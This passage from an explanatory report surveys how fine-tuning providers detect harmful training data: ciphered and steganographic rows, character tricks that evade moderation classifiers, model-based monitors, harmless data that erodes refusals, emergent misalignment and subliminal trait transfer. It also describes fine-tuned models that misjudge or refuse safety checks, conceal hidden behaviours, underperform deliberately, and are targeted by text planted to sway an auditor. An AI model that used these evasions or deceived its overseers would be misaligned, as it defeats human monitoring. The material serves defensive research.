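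Altered spelling can cause both failures without any cipher. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tested 12 models on Chinese text, comparing original passages with versions that changed some characters but kept the intended message. Across 176,916 paired evaluations, the models were systematically worse at moderating the altered versions. Some models misread the characters, some read them but didn't recover the message, and some recovered the message but misjudged it.

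### Strange-looking text can pass too

Text can look odd and still get a low harm score. Anyone who opened a training file and found thousands of rows like the Base64 line above would notice immediately, but a moderation classifier has categories for violence, hate and other harms, and normally none for text that looks odd. The moderation models that blocked no Base64 prompts evidently did not block text for looking odd, and Zhang and colleagues found little evidence that either model reacted to the encoded format itself.

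A provider could run a separate check for unusual data. When Youstra and colleagues told a stronger model to watch for ciphers, it caught all the prompts with scrambled characters but missed many of those hidden in ordinary-looking lines. Such a check also has to allow harmless data that looks odd. Halawi and colleagues note that it is hard to define "normal" data without excluding legitimate customers. For example, the harmless jobs in Youstra and colleagues' benchmark include training a model on protein sequences, strings of letters that look as meaningless to most people as a cipher.

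## Can a scanner decode the data, or flag it as suspicious?

An ordinary computer can reverse a standard encoding in a fraction of a second. Asking a capable language model to work out an unfamiliar one takes far more computation, and some checks are possible only after the provider has trained the customer's model. It makes sense to start with the methods that need the least computation and save the others for text that remains unexplained.

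### Reversing standard encodings

The easiest step is to convert text to a plain form before the classifier reads it. *DecipherGuard* (2025) adds this step to Llama Guard. A program looks for common forms of disguise, reverses any it finds, and passes the result to the moderation model, which the developers also trained further. Reversing Base64 takes a single call to a standard decoding function. Zhang and colleagues report that this approach fixes much of moderation models' weakness on encoded prompts.

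Recognising an encoding can be harder than reversing it. The word "data", for example, is valid Base64 and decodes to three meaningless bytes. A program that tries every decoder on every string will produce a lot of meaningless output, so it should keep only the results that read as text. The classifier should then score both the original and the decoded version, because the decoder may have garbled readable text. Somebody can also encode a text twice, so the program has to repeat the decoding until nothing more decodes.

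Some disguises change only the characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes wide versions of the Latin letters for use alongside Chinese and Japanese. A computer treats "Ｗａｔｅｒ" and "Water" as different strings, even though a person can see they are the same word. When Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 harmful prompts in wide letters, Llama Guard blocked 85 of them and WildGuard blocked none. *Normalisation*, which replaces variant characters with standard ones, would have given both models plain English.

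Unicode's normalisation rules convert wide letters to ordinary ones, but they don't replace a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one or delete invisible characters. A provider needs extra rules for those, and the rules have to allow for languages that use the same characters legitimately. Russian is written in Cyrillic, and Persian uses an invisible character to control how letters join. It is safest to normalise a copy for the scanner and leave the customer's file unchanged.

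### What letter statistics can detect

Decoders work only for encodings on the provider's list. Statistics can sometimes reveal an encoding that isn't on it.

English uses some letters much more than others. A simple letter substitution changes which letters are common, but it doesn't make the frequencies more even. The *index of coincidence*, which the American codebreaker William Friedman introduced in the 1920s, makes use of this. It is the chance that two letters picked at random from a text are the same:

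IC = Σᵢ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here nᵢ is the number of times letter i occurs, and N is the total number of letters. If all 26 letters are equally likely, the index is about 1/26, or 0.038. In English it is about 0.067, because a few common letters produce many of the matches.

The sentence "Water the plants on Friday" has 22 letters. A and T occur three times each, E, R and N occur twice each, and the other ten letters occur once. The top of the fraction is 6 + 6 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 18, the bottom is 22 × 21 = 462, and the index is 0.039. ROT13 replaces every A with N, every T with G, and so on, so the same counts belong to different letters and the index is still 0.039.

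This confirms that substitution leaves the index unchanged, but also shows that the index is unreliable for a single short row. The sentence is ordinary English, yet its index is almost exactly what random letters would give. Chance affects longer texts much less. In 1,000 random letters, the index rarely differs from 0.038 by more than 0.001, so a value of 0.066 would practically rule out noise. A provider should therefore calculate the index over many rows together.

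If a file has an index of coincidence of 0.066, but its most common letters are R, G and N instead of E, T and A, the scanner can infer that somebody probably substituted the letters of a real language. Halawi and colleagues estimate that about 100 characters are enough in principle to break such a substitution. Programs that do this by swapping letters until the result resembles a language have existed for decades, and they cost far less to run than a large model.

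Other statistical tests look at words and phrases. A language identifier estimates which language a passage is in, and low confidence in every language is a warning sign. *Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

PPL = exp[−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

The model reads the N tokens in order, and p is the probability it gives each token based on the tokens before it. If every token gets a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Scrambled text has a higher perplexity than fluent text.

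The table shows what a scanner could expect from a long passage of each kind.

| Text | Index of coincidence | Most common letters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | About 0.067 | E, T, A | Low |
| English with its letters substituted | About 0.067 | Others | High |
| Random letters | About 0.038 | None stand out | High |
| Rare language in Latin letters | Usually well above 0.038 | Depends on the language | High |
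| Message hidden in fluent English | About 0.067 | E, T, A | Low, or slightly raised |

These tests can miss a message hidden in fluent text, because the visible text is ordinary. Halawi and colleagues mention rejecting everything that isn't English as a possible defence, but point out that it would miss these messages too. It would also turn away every customer who works in another language.

The tests also have difficulty distinguishing an encoding from an unfamiliar language. *Rashid* studies how models learn languages they have never seen, using languages made by substituting the letters of ten existing ones, including Turkish, Hindi and Vietnamese. Substitution suited this purpose because it changes the spelling of words but preserves the grammar and patterns of usage. A provider that finds language-like text it can't identify may therefore have found either a cipher or a language its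 software doesn't know.

### Asking a model to work out the encoding

If a customer's model can learn an unfamiliar encoding from the training file, another model might be able to learn it from the same rows. The provider could show samples to a capable model, ask it for the encoding rule, and scan the decoded text as usual.

In 2024, Halawi and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could not decode either of the two encodings they tested, even with 25 samples. A few months later, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) used it to check conversations with models fine-tuned on the same two kinds of encoding. It decoded users' questions and identified the harmful content in them, so it flagged far more policy violations than o1-mini, the OpenAI model they used for their main tests.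 However, it often failed to decode the models' replies or didn't notice that they were encoded. The questions were multiple-choice, so a reply could be a single letter.

Egler and colleagues found further improvement with Claude Sonnet 4. In one audit, it read three rows of a training file, worked out the encoding, and wrote a new question in it. It had more trouble with messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, where decoding requires tracking word order over a longer passage.

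An auditor can work out an encoding in some audits without detecting encoded attacks reliably. When the auditor could only read rows of the training file, it flagged 23.1% of audits of malicious jobs at a false positive rate of 1%, and 43.1% at 5%. Only two of the eight kinds of attack in those figures used encodings, but the researchers describe encoded data as among the hardest to detect from the file alone.

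The evidence from 2026 is mixed. GPT-6 Sol's 94.2% recovery rate on a simple cipher suggests that such encodings are no longer much of an obstacle to the strongest models. But the failures in *Rashid* persisted even with step-by-step instructions, so a scanner that tries only English could fail on an encoding it would otherwise solve. A provider has an advantage over the model in that test because a training file may contain thousands of rows in the same encoding. The provider can also combine the model with an ordinary decoding program.

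The result also depends on which rows the model sees. If 1% of the rows in a file are encoded, a random sample of 25 contains none of them 78% of the time (0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78). With a sample of 300, the chance of missing them all falls to about 5%. The statistical tests take little compute and can help by selecting strange rows for the model to examine. They won't help find messages hidden in ordinary-looking rows, so the provider has to examine some of those rows too.

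A language model may also invent a plausible decoding. The provider can often check for this by asking for the rule as a short program, applying it in reverse to the decoded text, and comparing the result with the original. Testing the rule on many rows also helps, because a wrong rule that happens to work on one row is unlikely to turn hundreds of rows into sensible text.

The file might also contain text meant to manipulate the model that reads it, such as a statement that the data is harmless and that any sign to the contrary should be ignored. Egler and colleagues failed to distract their own auditor, but they think a sophisticated attacker might succeed. The scanner's safeguards can also interfere with the scan. The researchers chose Sonnet 4 over Opus 4, a larger Anthropic model, because Opus 4's safeguards made it refuse to work with explicit cipher content.

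### Flagging text as suspicious

The provider can also ask a model whether a row looks suspicious. This is easier than finding harmful content, since a model can recognise that a text is encoded even when it can't decode it.

The 2024 results already hinted at this. Davies and colleagues point out that the GPT-4 judge recognised few of the encoded outputs as harmful but put 91.1% of them in a category for unclear cases. A provider would have found nearly all of the encoded outputs only if it investigated unclear text instead of letting it through.

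Davies and colleagues tested the idea with two monitors, both made by prompting o1-mini. One looked for violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models, and the other for unusual conversations and signs that somebody was bypassing a safety mechanism. The researchers ran both on conversations with fine-tuned GPT-4o models, using two sets of prohibited questions.

| Encoding | Questions | Flagged by the policy monitor | Blocked after adding the suspicion monitor |
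|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled letters | 61 | 19.7% | 67.2% |
| Scrambled letters | 39 | 12.8% | 71.8% |
| Hidden in ordinary text | 61 | 32.8% | 65.6% |
| Hidden in ordinary text | 39 | 30.8% | 76.9% |

The last column also counts questions that the fine-tuned model itself refused. There were too few questions for differences of a few percentage points to mean much, but the suspicion monitor clearly helped in all four tests. The researchers expected similar results if a provider ran the monitors on training rows, which, for these encodings, resemble the later conversations.

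The monitor still passed a quarter to a third of the encoded conversations, even though it couldn't read them. The researchers examined its explanations to find out why. Their instructions had never defined "suspicious". The monitor often overlooked that the reply was encoded as well as the question, and it tended to trust the standing instruction at the start of the conversation, although a malicious customer could have written it. It flagged some conversations correctly but for the wrong reason, such as the model not using the encoding it was told to use. Davies and colleagues believe that a better monitor would flag nearly all of these conversations, but they didn't measure this.

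*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* supports that prediction for scrambled text but not for hidden messages. The stronger model, a version of Claude Sonnet, caught every scrambled prompt with instructions that included examples of what to look for. But it caught only 80.7% of the prompts in one encoding that hid messages in ordinary-looking lines and 45.8% in another, so better instructions may not be enough when the visible text looks normal.

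How suspicious a text seems also depends on what the monitor compares it with. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), a study of hidden messages written by language models, used a monitor that saw the public task and the text, but not the secret message or the encoding rule, and scored each text from 0 to 10. The researchers caution that such scores describe how unusual a text looks to one monitor, relative to one set of harmless texts. A provider would therefore have to set its threshold using harmless files from its own customers, and set it again whenever it changed the monitor.

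Testing a scanner on harmless prompts also shows whether its flags are evidence of an attack. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, WildGuard blocked 25 of 100 harmful prompts with altered characters, fewer than the 45 harmless plain-English prompts it blocked, so a block was poor evidence that it had detected an attack.

### Letting the fine-tuned model read the data

Once the customer has trained the model on the encoding, the provider has a model that can read it. Halawi and colleagues asked their fine-tuned GPT-4 whether its own encoded outputs were harmful, and it flagged 99.2% of them, close to the share that an ordinary GPT-4 flagged after the researchers decoded the text.

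Nearly all of those outputs were harmful, so a model that flagged everything would have done just as well. In a broader test, Youstra and colleagues asked fine-tuned models to judge the prompts they received. The models caught 87.4% to 99.9% of the harmful prompts in seven encodings. They caught fewer than 99% in only two, both of which hid messages in ordinary-looking text. The researchers gave the same task to models fine-tuned for legitimate purposes, using a mix of harmful and harmless prompts in plain text. Those models were at least 99.1% accurate on six of the seven test sets and 86.0% accurate on the other, so the method does not seem to depend on flagging everything.

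The main objection is that the provider is relying on a model that the customer may have corrupted. Halawi and colleagues note that a customer could also train the model to refuse any safety evaluation. A refusal would at least alert the provider, but a model trained to call harmful text harmless would be worse, because its answer would look like a pass. The figures above come from models that were not deliberately trained to misjudge text, so they are weak evidence of how the method would perform against a customer who expected it.

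The provider can reduce this risk by asking the fine-tuned model to translate the data instead of judging it. The provider can check the translation by encoding it again and comparing the result with the original, then give the plain text to a classifier that the customer has never influenced. The customer could still train the model to mistranslate, but a false translation would have to pass the check.

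*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses further training to make a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. The researchers first fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a single *adapter*, a small set of additional weights, to make all of those copies describe their own behaviour when asked. The provider can attach this adapter to a customer's model that wasn't used in the training, as long as that model was fine-tuned from the same original.

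The researchers tested the adapter on nine models that they had fine-tuned with encoded data to comply with harmful encoded requests. They asked each model a fixed set of questions, and another program condensed the answers into five guesses about what the model had learned. On average, one of the guesses was correct in 57.8% of runs. For seven of the nine models, this happened in at least one of five runs. The adapter was not trained on anything like encoded text. The models described no longer refusing requests but never mentioned the cipher. A provider could learn from these answers that something was wrong, but they wouldn't help it read the file.

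The adapter also partly addresses the problem of dishonest models. The researchers tested it on 56 models that other researchers had trained not to confess their hidden behaviours. An investigating agent using the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The agent had ten guesses per model, so the result is weaker than it may sound, but it suggests that the adapter can sometimes reveal what a model has been trained to deny.

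The adapter can also report problems that a model doesn't have. In a test for models that deliberately underperform, it reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from models that did so and in 15.8% of responses from models that had other problems. Before blocking a job on this evidence, a provider would need to know how often the adapter reports lost refusals in honest customers' models.

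### Honest data that looks strange

Many honest customers upload text that resembles an encoding, such as protein sequences, server logs with random identifiers, and software that includes Base64. Text in a rare language may also produce high perplexity because the model has seen little of it. Some customers need encoded examples to teach a model a legitimate skill.

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which presents a safety filter for AI systems that can take actions, pairs risky requests with harmless ones that use the same technique, so that a filter trained on them can't succeed by treating the encoding itself as evidence of harm. One harmless request asks to decode a Base64 message that says "Hello World", and another asks why web addresses write a space as "%20".

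Capable models seem to handle at least some kinds of unusual data well. In the work by Youstra and colleagues, the Claude monitor was 99.6% and 99.7% accurate on the benchmark's two protein test sets, which also included harmful prompts, even though it had instructions to look for ciphers. A perplexity threshold might well have flagged the protein sequences, because it measures only how surprising the text is, not what it is for.

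Rare languages are more difficult, partly because the suspicion may be justified. One of the harmless jobs that Egler and colleagues audited was in Kashmiri. Their auditor sometimes gave it a high risk score because the fine-tuned model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not especially helpful or coherent. Like the hypothetical study assistant, this model had lost some of its safeguards through benign training.

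The number of false alarms depends on what a provider does with a strange file. Suppose it receives 10,000 legitimate jobs, of which 2% contain unusual text, and five malicious jobs with encoded data. If it rejects every strange file, it stops all five malicious jobs but also 200 legitimate ones. If it uses a capable model to identify or decode the text, and the model correctly explains 95% of those 200 files, only ten legitimate jobs remain alongside the malicious ones. Employees could review that many and ask the customers what the data is and how to read it. A biologist can name the database that a protein sequence came from, and a customer who uses an unusual file format can supply the program that reads it. The provider can then test the explanation on the file.

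## What if every row is harmless on its own?

Decoding can recover a harmful meaning hidden in a row. It can't help when no row has a harmful meaning, because even a perfect decoder would return the same harmless question and answer. A file of such rows can still do damage, because training fits the model to all the rows together, and a tendency too slight to notice in one row can add up over thousands.

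A *row-level check* evaluates each row on its own. Moderation classifiers usually work this way, and so do monitors that scan one conversation at a time for suspicious text. A *set-level check* looks for patterns across many rows.

### The limit on row-level checks

Suppose that malicious rows follow a probability distribution M and harmless rows follow a distribution H. The *total variation distance* between them, TV(M, H), is the largest difference between the probabilities that M and H give to the same set of rows. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same row. For any row-level check,

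detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV(M, H)

A check flags some set A of possible rows and passes the rest. Its detection rate is M(A), the probability that a malicious row is in A, and its false positive rate is H(A). The difference between these rates can't exceed the total variation distance between M and H, which is defined as the largest such difference for any set. A check that makes some decisions at random is an average of checks that don't, so the limit applies to it too.

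*On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) credits this inequality to the literature on hypothesis testing and shows that some pairs of distributions reach the limit exactly. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI agents, notes that the limit covers everything the monitor receives, including any reference records. A provider therefore can't get around the limit by using a more capable model on the same evidence, and has to give the check more evidence to examine.

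*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) gives an example from universities. If the distance between AI-written text and the most similar student's work is 0.05, and the university allows a false positive rate of at most 1% for any student, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI-written submissions. The same arithmetic applies to training rows. If the distance between malicious and harmless rows is 0, the detection rate can't exceed the false positive rate, so the scan does no better than flagging rows at random.

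Davies and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on ordinary-looking rows that were each harmless could make OpenAI models answer prohibited multiple-choice questions. Row-level checks, which carried no information from one row to the next, flagged few of the exchanges, though the same checks helped to block most encoded ones. The experiment doesn't show how well a check of the whole set of rows would have done.

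### Why it helps to look at many rows

Coin tosses show how much a set-level check can gain. Suppose a provider must distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 55% of the time. For a single toss, the total variation distance is 0.05. At a false positive rate of 1%, that distance limits the detection rate to 6%, but the best possible check, which flags one in every fifty heads, achieves only 1.1%.

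Over 1,000 tosses, the fair coin averages 500 heads and the biased coin 550. The standard deviation, or how much the count typically varies by chance, is about 16 for both coins, so the averages are about three standard deviations apart. If the provider flags any coin that lands heads at least 537 times, it wrongly flags about 1% of fair coins and catches about 80% of biased ones. The same limit applies to this check, but the distance is now between whole sequences of 1,000 tosses and is about 0.89.

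The separation grows with the square root of the number of tosses, so detecting a slighter pattern takes far more data. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time would need about 25,000 tosses to be as easy to distinguish from a fair one.

A set-level check can work even when no row-level check can. Suppose half of the biased coins favour heads and half favour tails, and the provider doesn't know which kind it has. A single toss is then equally likely to be heads or tails, just as with a fair coin, so the distance is 0. But over 1,000 tosses, a biased coin will still tend to land on one side too often. Flagging any coin that lands on either side at least 541 times catches about 73% of the biased coins, again with a false positive rate of about 1%.

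The provider still has to know what to count, and a training file has words, topics, response lengths, punctuation and all the relationships between them. If the provider tests 1,000 unrelated patterns with a false positive rate of 1% each, a clean file will trigger about ten false alarms. To keep the rate for the whole file near 1%, the provider would have to lower the rate for each test to about 0.001%. The chance of catching the 55% pattern in a file of 1,000 rows would then fall from 80% to about 13%. A file of 4,000 rows would raise that chance to about 98%, but the customer decides how many rows to upload.

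Honest files also contain strong patterns, because customers use the files to teach a model a pattern. Every response in Microsoft's Clippy file is sarcastic, so a check that rejected files with strong patterns would reject it, along with most other honest files. The provider needs to know which patterns are normal and which lead to harm. Davies and colleagues add that training files can be very large, and that auditing many individually harmless items is expensive and prone to false alarms.

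### Ordinary data that weakens refusals

Like the hypothetical study assistant, a model can lose some of its refusals even if nobody has put a pattern in the file to weaken them. Qi and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on popular public datasets. Alpaca and Dolly pair written instructions with suitable responses, and LLaVA-Instruct is used to train models to discuss images. After one pass through each dataset, the researchers gave the models their 330 harmful requests. The table shows the share of answers that received the worst score, 5 out of 5.

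| Training data | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Alpaca | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Dolly | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0% | 18.8% |

For comparison, the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 88.8% after training on ten openly harmful examples. But a model that gives the worst kind of answer to nearly a third of harmful requests is still unsafe. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among those where refusals weakened most.

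Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The model may forget some of its safety training while learning something else, or the new data may upset a balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Alpaca trains a model to follow thousands of instructions, and the model may become more likely to follow harmful ones as well. Larger adjustments at each training step and smaller batches of rows generally made the problem worse, but more passes through the data did not necessarily do so.

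Adding examples of proper refusals only partly helped. Mixing 250 of them into Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%. The rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, still about four times the rate before fine-tuning.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same effect more recently in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*. They fine-tuned three openly downloadable models on Dolly after removing any harmful rows, then used the same 330 requests and averaged the 1-to-5 scores. The average rose from 1.13 to 2.25 for Llama 2, from 1.28 to 2.74 for Llama 3 and from 1.69 to 2.20 for Qwen2. However, they had also removed examples of refusals, which an honest customer might have left in, and none of these models is recent.

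Not all harmless data has this effect. Huang and colleagues report that training a model only on short texts labelled by sentiment barely changed how harmful its answers were, possibly because such rows teach the model to output a label and give it no practice in carrying out varied instructions. But the survey's experiments also used small training adjustments, partly because the researchers had seen that these did not increase harmful answers much. The result may therefore be due as much to the settings as to the data.

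This is difficult for providers because honest customers typically upload files like Alpaca. A set-level check that compares a new file with those customers' files would find nothing unusual, since the new file is benign too.

### How detectors performed in 2026

An attacker could exploit this weakness by choosing or altering rows for their effect on the model. Li and colleagues ran Llama Guard on several sets of 100 rows. It flagged 87 of 100 openly harmful rows, but only 7 of 100 originally harmful rows that the researchers had altered. Fine-tuning on the altered rows alone still raised the models' average scores to between 3.58 and 4.32. Llama Guard flagged no rows in three other sets, which came from ordinary data, yet fine-tuning on these sets also made the models more harmful, though usually less so. A row of ordinary trivia is safe to read, so passing these sets wasn't a mistake in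 the usual sense.

The researchers also tested quality filters, which many developers use to score rows of training data and discard the worst. One filter that discarded the lowest-scoring 30% of a file removed 94% of the openly harmful rows and none of the altered ones. Even when it kept only the highest-scoring 10% of the file, over 90% of the altered rows remained.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied a different harm, in which one contributor to a shared dataset plants ordinary-looking rows that make the trained model reveal other people's contributions. They tested several filters and methods for finding unusual data. The best had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines precision P with the detection rate R:

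F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect filter scores 1. A filter that scores 0.378 could have a precision and detection rate of about 38% each, or it could flag only malicious rows but catch just 23% or so of them. In the researchers' standard setup, about 2% of the rows were malicious, so flagging everything would have scored about 0.04. The best filter did much better than that, but Furukawa and Oprea report that it left most of the malicious rows undetected.

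### Narrow bad examples and emergent misalignment

Moderation classifiers have categories for content such as violence and hate, but not for code with security flaws or poor financial advice. Training on narrow bad examples like these can make a model behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. For example, a model trained to write insecure code might start giving hostile answers to questions about everyday life. Betley and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and later researchers have disagreed about how common and how stable it is.

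*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) counts a case as emergent misalignment only if the bad behaviour increases on prompts outside the subject of the training data, the content of the answers also lies outside that subject, and the change in behaviour is genuine. A model that inserts insecure code into answers to unrelated prompts would not qualify, because it is only repeating what it learned.

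The benchmark applies the same procedure to eight openly downloadable models and thirteen datasets, with harmless datasets for comparison, and measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately. Two models with the same overall rate of bad answers can be misaligned in entirely different ways, so a provider that tracks only that rate could miss an important difference. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect also varies between test questions. A short test with the wrong questions could therefore miss it.

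Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for the effect in 12 openly downloadable models and found it consistently in only two. Both had more than 200 billion weights, and the effect generally increased with model size across the 12 models (a correlation of 0.67). This is only partly reassuring for a provider, because the models that customers pay to fine-tune may also be large.

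The same study suggests that providers can reduce the problem without identifying the bad rows. The models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept more than 90% of the performance on the task. When a company ran the training and the researchers couldn't stop it partway, making smaller adjustments at each step removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

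It is harder to tell whether such remedies remove the problem or hide it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an appendix by Schreiber and Goldstein in which early stopping removed the effect in one model but only suppressed it in another. It also cites research in which three mitigations reduced misalignment, but some still appeared in particular contexts, including after harmless prompts.

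*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises doubts about both the effect and its apparent cures. Narrow training data did produce misalignment, but the result was highly sensitive to seemingly minor features of that data. A few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, though most of this recovery depended on differences in response length. Once the researchers removed those differences without changing what the responses meant, further training could again misalign and then realign the models, repeatedly.

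Row-level checks are less limited here, because a bad row does differ from a good one. A security tool may find the flaw in a piece of code, and a doctor could recognise dangerous medical advice. But the provider would need a reliable check for each subject its customers train on, and each check would have to allow for the mistakes in honest customers' files.

Some everyday data also seems to make models slightly misaligned. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used 1,000 rows from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, all of which had passed content moderation. All four models tested gained the least misalignment when the rows that a forecasting system identified as risky were removed, although a simpler classifier tied with it on one model. Removing half the rows at random was the worst of the four options on three models, worse even than removing nothing. The benefit therefore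 depended on which rows were removed, not simply on training on less data.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In *subliminal learning*, a student model picks up a trait from training data that has no apparent connection with that trait. The data comes from a teacher model that has the trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) closely followed their design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* to find out when it occurs.

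The researchers told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only outputs made up entirely of numbers and separators, which left 10,000 rows per dataset. They then trained a student model on these rows without showing it the instruction about the animal. After training, they asked the student about its favourite animal, using 50 differently worded prompts and collecting 100 answers to each.

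Before training, 8.9% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, mentioned wolves. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, up to 50.4% did. With a different system prompt in both training and testing, the share reached 97.9%. No moderation classifier could have detected the preference in the lists of numbers, and a human reviewer would have had no reason to object to any row.

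The result depended strongly on the method of training. The researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and adds a small adapter:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are two narrow matrices, the *rank* r controls how narrow they are, and α scales the change. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, ordinary training can adjust 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000. With the model's default instruction, the share of answers that mentioned wolves was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The rank with the strongest effect also varied by animal, and a preference for dolphins never transferred.

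The standing instruction also mattered. When the student saw its default instruction in training but none in testing, at most 13.1% of its answers mentioned wolves. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to transmit behaviour. That makes it less likely to happen by accident, but a customer may well deploy a model with the instruction it saw in training, which favours transfer. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, whose training procedure OpenAI doesn't describe in detail.

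Transfer normally requires the student and teacher to start from the same base model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues proved that, when they do, one sufficiently small training step on any output from the teacher, whatever its content, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. But that move may be too small to change the student's output, and real training involves many steps, so the theorem is compatible with the failures that Nief and colleagues observed.

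*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) attributes the transfer to a slight preference in the teacher's choices that accumulates as the student trains. Each choice reveals almost nothing, like a single toss of a biased coin. Earlier work, summarised in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), found that the transfer depends on a small number of tokens, at points where teachers with different traits would have made different predictions. Hiding those tokens from the student mostly prevented the transfer. But to find them, a provider would need to know or guess which traits to compare. The guess may not have to be exact, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up traits similar to the teacher's.

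Egan and colleagues note that misaligned behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a harmless preference for an animal. With their method, a provider can look for an unwanted trait without knowing what it is. The method needs several datasets from the same teacher, on different tasks. The provider trains a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and records how the weights change. A trait that the teacher puts into every dataset should change the weights by a similar amount each time, while the changes from task-specific skills should vary.

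Suppose three datasets move the weights in the direction of a hidden trait by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and in the direction of a useful skill by 2, 5 and 8. The average is 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill, so averaging alone would mostly reveal the skill. If the two vary independently, the method in effect divides each average by its variance, which is about 0.0067 for the trait and 6 for the skill. The trait then scores 150 and the skill 0.83, so the trait stands out. The provider can then exaggerate that direction in a model and see how its answers change.

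In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the method recovered the teachers' favourite animals even though nobody had specified what to look for, and removing the direction it found suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance. It always returns some direction, even if there is no hidden trait, so somebody has to interpret the result. It also assumes that the trait isn't needed for the tasks. A company could use it to check a supplier from which it buys many datasets, but a provider could not use it on a single file from a customer. Splitting the file would help little if all its rows teach the same task.

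## Can data be judged by its likely effect on the model?

A provider has the model that the customer wants to train, so it can run each row through it beforehand and estimate how training on that row would change the model, instead of judging the row by its meaning. This approach suits ordinary datasets that weaken refusals, because their text contains nothing a moderation classifier would flag.

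### Directions in hidden states

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, a token's hidden state is a list of numbers, usually several thousand, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. When a model processes responses that comply with harmful requests and responses that refuse the same requests, the two groups of points tend to lie in different places. The line from the average refusal to the average compliance gives a *direction*. The position of any other text along that line is its *projection*, which indicates how closely the text resembles compliance.

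This example uses made-up numbers and only two dimensions. The average refusal is at (1, 0) and the average compliant response is at (5, 3). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the direction scaled to length 1 is (0.8, 0.6). The projection of a point (x, y) onto this direction is 0.8x + 0.6y. The untrained model's own answer to a harmless prompt is at (2, 1), with a projection of 2.2. The table compares it with three responses that a customer's file might contain for that prompt.

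| Response in the file | Hidden state | Projection | Shift from the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2) | 4.4 | +2.2 |
| B | (5, −3) | 2.2 | 0 |
| C | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −2.0 |

Training on response A should make the model more compliant, and training on C should make it less so. Response B scores zero even though it is more than twice as far from the model's own answer as the other two, because the difference is at right angles to the compliance direction. B might differ in language or format, for example.

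### DataShield

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first examined how fine-tuning on harmless data changes a model's hidden states. In Llama 3 8B, the hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts were still easy to tell apart after fine-tuning, but those for harmful prompts had shifted far toward compliance. The model apparently still recognised harmful requests but had become more likely to answer them. This fits one of Qi and colleagues' suggested explanations, that fine-tuning upsets the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, better than their other one, that the model forgets its safety training.

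DataShield measures how much each row would add to this shift. It needs a small reference set, here 100 harmful prompts, each with one refusal and one harmful answer. At each layer, it averages the hidden states over the tokens of each response, then averages the results separately for refusals and harmful answers. Subtracting the refusal average from the harmful-answer average gives that layer's compliance direction v.

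Some layers separate the two groups better than others. To choose one, DataShield calculates

CAS = B / (B + W)

B is the spread between the two groups' averages along the direction v, and W is the spread within the groups. A value near 1 means the groups barely overlap. The best layer was the 14th in both Llama models tested and the 19th in Qwen2.5-7B.

At that layer, each row receives a score:

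CSS = [h(response in the file) − h(model's own response)] · v

Here h is the average hidden state over a response, and v has length 1. The last column of the table above uses this calculation. The provider then removes the rows with the highest scores.

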